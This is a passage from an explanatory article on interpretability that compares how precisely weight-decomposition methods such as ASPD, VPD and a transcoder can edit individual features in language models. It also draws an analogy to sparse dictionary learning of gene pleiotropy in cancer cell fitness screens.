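ASPD and the transcoder scored clearly higher than random edits, but still low. Even in the best case, about 95% of the measured change was in features other than the target. About 32 of the SAE's features are active at once, so an edit that changed all of them equally and activated no others would score about 0.03.

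The ratios also overstate ASPD's advantage. On Qwen, its score is almost the same as the transcoder's, but its ratio is higher because random ASPD edits score only about 0.008, compared with 0.020 for random transcoder edits. The same thing happened when the researchers targeted up to 50 features at once. ASPD scored 11.1 ± 0.6 times the random score and the transcoder 2.0 ± 0.1 times, but the scores themselves were 0.044 and 0.039.

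VPD did no better than chance, but Cao and colleagues trained this version themselves, and its components in the two larger models were close to uninterpretable. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found that the original form of VPD did not reproduce single matrices accurately enough for their comparison. These results suggest that the method does not yet transfer easily to larger models, but they do not contradict the emoticon edit in the small model. The scoring may also favour ASPD and the transcoder, because the SAE used to score the edits selects its active features by the same rule as they do.

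The scores may be low partly because ASPD's switches exist only in the decomposition. Subtracting $u_c r_c^{T}$ from the real matrix changes the output by $-(r_c\cdot x)\,u_c$ on every input, including inputs for which the switch would have been off. ASPD also does not require its components to add up to $W$, so a subtracted component may not have been part of the matrix.

VPD's training addresses both problems by requiring the components to sum to the weights and to be removable in any combination. But when Cao and colleagues added a version of the removal requirement to the transcoder, its ratio on Qwen fell from 2.5 to 1.0. They could adapt only the random removals, not the adversarial ones, and they still think the requirement could be useful.

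The scores also measure features at the output of one matrix, not the model's answers. Later layers might filter out much of the disturbance or amplify it. Yan and colleagues propose a split that needs less computation, in which each part reads from and writes to only a few coordinates. They applied it to a model with 27 billion parameters to find which parts a task depends on, but did not test it for editing.

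### The same mathematics applied to genes

Geneticists have used sparse dictionaries to split the effects of genes into parts. *Sparse dictionary learning recovers pleiotropy from human cell fitness screens* (Pan, Kwon and colleagues, 2021) analysed experiments that disabled genes one at a time in 675 lines of cancer cells and recorded how well the cells grew. Each gene's effect is a list of 675 numbers, one per cell line. The paper's method, Webster, approximates each list as a weighted sum of at most four entries from a dictionary of 220, much as an SAE rebuilds an activation vector from a few features. Webster learned both the dictionary and the weights, called loadings, from the growth data alone.

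About nine in ten dictionary entries matched a biological function known from earlier research. For example, the gene SHOC2 takes part in a signalling pathway that often drives cancer, and Webster described the effect of losing it as

$$\text{SHOC2} \approx 0.9\,\text{KRAS} + 0.8\,\text{NRAS} + 0.2\,\text{EGFR} + 0.2\,\text{FGFR}$$

where each term stands for the loss of signalling through one route. The KRAS term was strongest in cells with KRAS mutations, and the NRAS term in cells with NRAS mutations, although Webster had no information about mutations.

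The researchers described the effects of 2,921 genes in this way. Among the genes whose effects Webster approximated well, with a correlation of at least 0.4, 53% had a loading of at least 0.25 on two or more functions. That percentage depends on the cut-offs and the size of the dictionary. A larger dictionary might divide one function into two and make more genes look pleiotropic, which is the same problem as feature splitting.

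Identifying these functions does not make it possible to edit them separately. The protein from the gene KAT2A belongs to two molecular complexes, and Webster gives the gene a loading of 1 on STAGA and 0.2 on ATAC. Disabling KAT2A affects both. If losing part of the gene's activity simply scaled the effect down, disabling it halfway would give loadings of 0.5 and 0.1, in the same proportion. To affect only ATAC, a biologist would have to choose a different gene, such as ADA2A, which has a loading of 0.26 on ATAC and 0 on STAGA.

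### Why weights may be easier to change separately

Deleting a whole neuron, like knocking out a gene, is a single change that removes everything the neuron does. But an engineer can also independently adjust each of the hundreds or thousands of numbers in the neuron's output column. If the column is the sum of a strong feature and a weak one, the engineer can subtract the weak one and keep the strong one, as PISCES does.

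Part of this contrast arises because Webster's data contain only gene knockouts. A milder mutation in a pleiotropic gene might damage the part of a protein that binds to one partner and leave the rest working. But biologists have to find such a mutation, and the protein's structure may not allow one, whereas an engineer can set any weight in a network to any value.

Even with that freedom, editing one component can affect other features, because changing what a component writes changes the output for every input that is not perpendicular to its read direction. Even if a decomposition correctly assigned one component to each of the pentagon's five features, rewriting one component would still change the output when any of the other four features was present.

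The read direction here comes from the decomposition instead of a formula, but this is the same kind of change that ROME makes, so some interference with other inputs is again unavoidable. A decomposition may still help the engineer choose a direction that matters for only one kind of input, and it shows which other inputs use the same component.

A decomposition also cannot separate two behaviours that use the same component for the same purpose. The component that matters on a quarter of all tokens probably does one job that many behaviours depend on, much like the enzyme involved in phenylketonuria. To change that job for only one behaviour, an engineer would have to add a new component that responds to something specific to that behaviour.
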